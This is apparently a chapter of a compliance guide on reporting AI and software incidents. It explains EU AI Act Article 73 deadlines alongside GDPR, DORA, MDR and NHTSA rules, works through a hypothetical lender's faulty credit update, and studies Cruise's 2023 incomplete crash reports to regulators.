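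The lender should treat the case as level 4 and inform the software company at once, which the Commission's draft interprets as within 24 hours. It should not wait for legal certainty, because other lenders that installed the same update may still be refusing people paid in francs.

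## Reporting an incident to the authorities

Once the lender has warned the software company that its update reads Swiss francs as zero, the company must decide whether to tell an authority too, and how soon. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority in each member state where the incident occurred. This authority checks products already on sale, and for credit systems in banks it is normally the financial regulator.

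### Article 73 step by step

The provider must report as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. It also has an outer limit, which depends on the harm:

- 15 days after becoming aware of the serious incident, in most cases;
- 10 days if somebody has died, with a duty to report at once on suspicion that the system caused the death;
- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement".

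The two-day limit can apply to a company that sells credit software, which could easily overlook it because it doesn't run infrastructure such as power plants. The limit covers widespread infringements, which are, roughly, breaches of EU law protecting individuals that harm people in several member states. They include the same unlawful practice by the same company in at least three member states at once, which one faulty update can cause.

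Weekends count towards these limits, but the day of the event does not. A limit that ends on a weekend or public holiday moves to the next working day. A two-day limit always includes two working days, so a provider that becomes aware of an incident on a Friday normally has until Tuesday.

It is less clear when a provider becomes "aware". The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) says the deadlines run once the provider knows of a potentially serious incident and has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one. In the article itself, the link triggers the duty to report immediately, while awareness alone starts the 15 days. If a provider hears of an incident on 1 March and traces it to its system on 20 March, the deadline is 4 April on Taylor Wessing's reading and 16 March on the literal one. One argument for the later date is that the Act defines a serious incident by what the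 system led to, and a provider cannot be aware of that without some idea of the cause. But this reading would give more time to a provider that investigates slowly. The earlier date is safer to plan for.

The time limits can also start when the deployer becomes aware of the incident, "where applicable". Those words may refer only to the case in Article 26 where a deployer can't reach the provider and has to report the incident itself. On a broader reading, the software company's time limit starts when the lender learns of the incident, even if the lender tells nobody for two weeks. That is another reason for the software company's contracts to require deployers to notify it within 24 hours.

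The first report may be incomplete, and the article sets no deadline for the complete one. Meanwhile, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authority before making a repair that could spoil the evidence, but it does not have to wait for permission. It can therefore announce the repair in its first report and carry it out the same day.

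The authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures, which under general EU product law can include a recall. It must also notify the Commission immediately. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority informs the national bodies that protect them.

A provider that takes its full 15 days to report an incident delays the authority by 15 days. If another lender of the same size kept using the faulty update from 14 to 27 March, it would wrongly refuse about 440 people in those ten working days, and its officers would miss more than 260 of those errors.

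### When another law already requires a report

Article 73 requires less of providers that already report under other EU laws. If an AI system is a medical device or a safety component of one, Article 73 requires its provider to report only infringements of fundamental rights. If an image-reading tool misses tumours and patients come to harm, the manufacturer reports that under the Medical Device Regulation. If the tool works so much worse for women that it discriminates on a large scale, the manufacturer also has to report that under Article 73.

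The same reduction applies to providers of Annex III systems who have equivalent reporting duties under EU law. Even if the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU law on IT risk in finance, counted as equivalent, a bank that builds its own credit system would gain little. Faulty credit decisions usually cause harm by infringing fundamental rights, and the bank would still have to report those infringements.

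### Parallel deadlines

One fault can trigger several reporting duties, each with its own starting event. The table includes the US rule for automated driving, which applies to cases like Cruise's but not to the lender. The rule is an order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, to named manufacturers and operators, and its current version is the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025).

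| Rule | Who reports | What starts the time limit | First report | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | The organisation responsible for the data | Becoming aware of a personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours, where feasible | In stages, without undue delay |
| DORA | Banks and other financial firms | Classifying an IT incident as major | 4 hours, and normally no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of the incident | Intermediate report 72 hours after the first; final report a month after that |
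| Medical Device Regulation, Article 87 | The manufacturer | Becoming aware of a serious incident or, for the two-day limit, of a serious public health threat | 15 days; 10 for a death or unexpected serious decline in health; 2 for a public health threat | Complete report after an incomplete first one |
| US order on automated driving | Named manufacturers and operators | Notice of a crash | 5 calendar days for severe crashes; the 15th of the next month for certain lesser ones | The 15th of the month after materially new information |

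The American time limit is the hardest to postpone because a company has "notice" when it receives alleged facts from any source, including a news report or a lawsuit, whether or not it has verified them. The five-day limit covers crashes in which the system was engaged within 30 seconds beforehand and somebody died or went to hospital, an airbag opened, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian or cyclist. For fully automated vehicles, it also covers crashes after which a vehicle had to be towed. A late, incomplete or untruthful report can bring a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

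The order lasts three years from April 2025. NHTSA confirmed in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (May 2026) that it would keep the order in its current form for now and planned to turn it into a regulation. It declined to require companies to report near misses, partly because this would mean more work for them. NHTSA also uses consumer complaints and media reports to decide whether to investigate.

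Providers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, report serious incidents to the European Commission (Foo, 2025, *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply*, Reuters). act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists reporting limits of 2, 5, 10 and 15 days, updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution. That timetable matches the voluntary code of practice for these models. The lender's software company should not use it, because Article 73 has no five-day limit and no fixed date for a final report.

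### The lender's reports in March 2028

Suppose the lender is a bank using a redesigned credit system that came onto the market in January 2028, so the AI Act applies in full. The faulty update goes live on 1 March, and staff understand the fault on 13 March, the ninth working day. Two lenders in two other member states have installed the same update.

| Time | What happens | Report or time limit | Where lawyers could disagree |
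|---|---|---|---|
| Wed 1 March | The update goes live | None | Whether the officers' reversals already made the lender aware |
| Mon 13 March, 10:00 | A Swiss employer calls; the supervisor stops automatic refusals | DORA's 24 hours start | Whether a wrong calculation is an IT incident under DORA |
| 15:00 | Staff understand the fault | The GDPR's 72 hours start | Whether this is a personal data breach |
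| 16:00 | The lender calls the software company, then writes to the financial regulator; the software company warns the other two lenders | The AI Act's limits start | Whose knowledge counts |
| 17:00 | The lender classifies the incident as major | DORA notification due by 21:00 | Whether it meets the thresholds |
| Tue 14 March, 11:00 | The software company reproduces the fault on a saved copy | Article 73 report due immediately | Whether the infringement is on a large scale |
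| 15:00 | It sends an incomplete report to three authorities and announces the repair | The authorities' seven days start | Whether the repair needs an announcement |
| Wed 15 March | | Two-day limit ends | Whether this is a widespread infringement |
| Thu 16 March | The lender finishes counting: 400 wrong refusals, 240 uncorrected | GDPR limit ends at 15:00; DORA intermediate report due by 21:00 | |
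| Tue 21 March | | The authorities' seven days end | |
| Tue 28 March | | 15-day limit ends | |

The software company should report under Article 73, although it could argue that it doesn't have to. DLA Piper (2025) notes that many terms in the definition of a serious incident are undefined or vague, and the one that matters here is "on a large scale". If the other two lenders are of similar size and also ran the update for nine days, there are 1,200 wrong refusals in three countries, 720 of them uncorrected. Those totals make a large-scale infringement more plausible than 240 cases at one bank would, and they make it plausible that the two-day limit applies.

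An incomplete report on 14 March meets the limit on nearly every reading. Even if the officers' first reversals on 1 March had made the lender aware, the 15 days would not end until 16 March. Only an authority that combined that early date with the two-day limit could call the report late, and its case would be weak, since each officer knew of single errors and nobody knew of the pattern. The report could be as short as this:

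> Since 1 March our update has read incomes in foreign currencies as zero. It has caused one lender to refuse loans wrongly, and at least 240 of those refusals may still stand. Two more lenders use the update. All three have stopped automatic refusals. We will restore the previous version today and have kept a copy of the faulty one. We will send exact figures by 17 March.

The lender's own duties are less certain. The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of *security* that leads to the loss, alteration or disclosure of data. The update altered people's recorded incomes, but nobody broke in and no safeguard failed. The update is probably not a breach in this sense, because otherwise almost any bug that affects personal data would be one. The lender could still send the data protection authority a short precautionary notice, since the financial regulator may have to inform that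 authority anyway. If the lender does not send one, it should record why.

DORA covers failures as well as attacks, so a faulty update can qualify as a major incident. The incident must affect a critical service and, if no attacker was involved, meet at least two further thresholds. This fault met one of them by lasting more than 24 hours. Another is an effect on more than 10 percent of the clients using the service. The lender received about 4,090 applications over the nine days. It wrongly refused 400 of them (9.8 percent), but misread the income in 570 of the applications it refused (13.9 percent). The fault therefore meets this threshold only if applicants whom the lender would have refused anyway count as affected, which is open to argument. This may not matter, because damage to the integrity of data can also meet a threshold, and the lender was not meeting its regulatory duties when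 it assessed borrowers on salaries of zero. The lender should classify the incident as major.

Within two days, the financial regulator will then have a DORA notification and an AI Act notice from the lender, and a report from the software company. One person at each company should compare all three documents before they go out. If the lender reports 240 uncorrected refusals and the software company mentions only "some misread data", the regulator will wonder what else the documents leave out.

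### Cruise: a report that left out the dragging

Cruise, which was mostly owned by General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her at about 18.6 miles per hour and stopped. The Cruise car then pulled over, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet.

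In January 2024, Cruise (2024) published a report that it and GM had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but no regulators.

#### Why pulling over caused harm

The car's software could respond to a collision with an emergency stop or, if it classified the collision as less severe, by pulling over to the outermost lane. Just before the impact, the car's laser sensors detected only the pedestrian's raised leg. The software therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it, classified the crash as a side collision and selected the pullover. The car was already in the outermost lane, but because of an error in its map, the software did not recognize this as a place to stop.

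The first stop lasted less than a tenth of a second, too short for a remote operator to intervene. The car then reached 7.7 miles per hour. It made its final stop because one wheel was turning differently from the others; the software had not recognised a person underneath. Exponent concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid hitting her, but that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

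Pulling over is sensible after a scraped mirror, because stopping in traffic is also dangerous. But it is safe only if the software has correctly identified what the car hit and located that person or object. Otherwise, the car should stay where it is until a human has checked, even if it blocks a lane.

#### What the regulators heard

At 3:45 the next morning, an engineering director told colleagues in Cruise's internal chat that the car had moved again after the impact. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met any officials that day. According to notes from the preparation for the NHTSA meeting, the deputy general counsel considered the dragging the "biggest issue candidly".

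Cruise staff did not plan to raise the dragging. They intended to play a 45-second video, let it "speak for itself" and answer questions. In the meetings with the mayor's office, NHTSA and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), the engineer's internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. In the NHTSA meeting, according to at least two participants, he also paused the video after the first impact and did not restart it. No one in these meetings asked about the dragging, and no one from Cruise mentioned it. City transport, police and fire officials saw the whole video that afternoon and asked about the dragging.

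Cruise sent NHTSA the video within hours, but the DMV did not receive it until 13 October. California DMV's *GM Cruise Order of Suspension Driverless Testing* states that the footage shown to the department ended at the first stop, and that the department learned of the later movement from another agency. Most Cruise participants remembered playing the full video, but one agreed with the DMV. A forensic check of the engineer's computer could not determine how much was played. If Cruise had sent every authority a written summary with the video attached at the same time, their access to the footage would not have depended on the connection used to play it, and there would have been a record of what each one received.

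#### The paralegal's reports

The order in force in 2023 required a report within one day and an update after ten. Companies were to give "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details" on the form. Cruise left the drafting to a paralegal, who said he did not know about the dragging. His supervising lawyer and the deputy general counsel knew about it when they received the draft for approval. Among other changes, the reviewers replaced "launching" with "deflecting" in the account of how the pedestrian landed in front of the car, but no one discussed adding the dragging.

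For the ten-day report, the paralegal asked colleagues whether there were any updates, "in particular, any status on the ped". One replied "unfortunately no", meaning that he had no news of the pedestrian's medical condition. The paralegal took this to mean that there were no updates of any kind and reported to NHTSA that nothing had changed. Cruise did not require a lawyer to check reports without updates. The dragging first appeared in the third report, on 3 November, after GM pressed for its inclusion and Cruise's chief legal officer ordered it.

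The current American order no longer requires a company to file an update after ten days if it has nothing new to report. This removes some pointless paperwork, but also a fixed date on which the company might notice an omission in its first report. The ten-day update didn't help at Cruise, because the person filing it only looked for new information and did not check the first report against the facts.

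Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and a fixation on early news stories that wrongly said the Cruise car had caused the accident. Cruise had paged up to 200 people into a virtual "war room", but nobody was in charge of what the company told officials. Senior lawyers and government affairs staff relied on an engineer to make disclosures that were their responsibility.

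#### The permits and the penalties

On 24 October 2023 the California DMV immediately suspended Cruise's permits to deploy and test driverless cars. According to its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, the company could still test with a safety driver. The department's main grounds were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Its order said the undisclosed manoeuvre "increased the risk of, and may have caused, further injury" (California DMV). Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update, Newsday reported.

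Three financial penalties followed in 2024:

- The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services, imposed $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which Cruise had withheld information, according to Carrier Management (2024).
- NHTSA imposed $1.5 million in a consent order for incomplete crash reports. The order also required a plan for better reporting and quarterly meetings for at least two years.
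- Cruise agreed to pay $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

Together the fines come to about $2.1 million. SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian Dragging Incident* (2024) puts Cruise's settlement with the pedestrian at $8 million, and criticises the commission for relying on the inquiry Cruise had paid for instead of investigating independently, as the city's transport agency had asked. Losing the permits was a far heavier sanction than the fines, because Cruise's business depended on the promise of driverless rides.

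#### Did Cruise mean to mislead?

Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish any intent to mislead regulators. The firm considered it implausible that Cruise would hide the video from one agency while sending it to another on the same day. But in November 2024 Cruise admitted the criminal charge of providing a false record to NHTSA with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. Prosecutors agreed to drop the case if Cruise met its obligations for three years.

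These findings partly concern different acts. Cruise's own summary limits the finding on intent to the oral briefings of 3 October, while the charge was about the written report. Companies also sign such agreements to avoid a trial, so the admission does not prove what any one employee was thinking. For the written report, the admission is still stronger evidence than the opinion of a law firm working for the company. Some of the report's reviewers knew about the dragging, and a bad connection can't explain why the report left it out.

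Quinn Emanuel recommended that a senior engineer and a regulatory lawyer approve every accident report. That might not have been enough on 3 October, when lawyers did review the draft. Before drafting a report, the lender and the software company could also have the engineer who knows the incident best write down the worst fact about it. Whoever signs the report would then check that it includes that fact. The worst fact would have been that the car moved 20 feet with a woman underneath in Cruise's case, and it is that 240 people still have a refusal they should never have received in the lender's.
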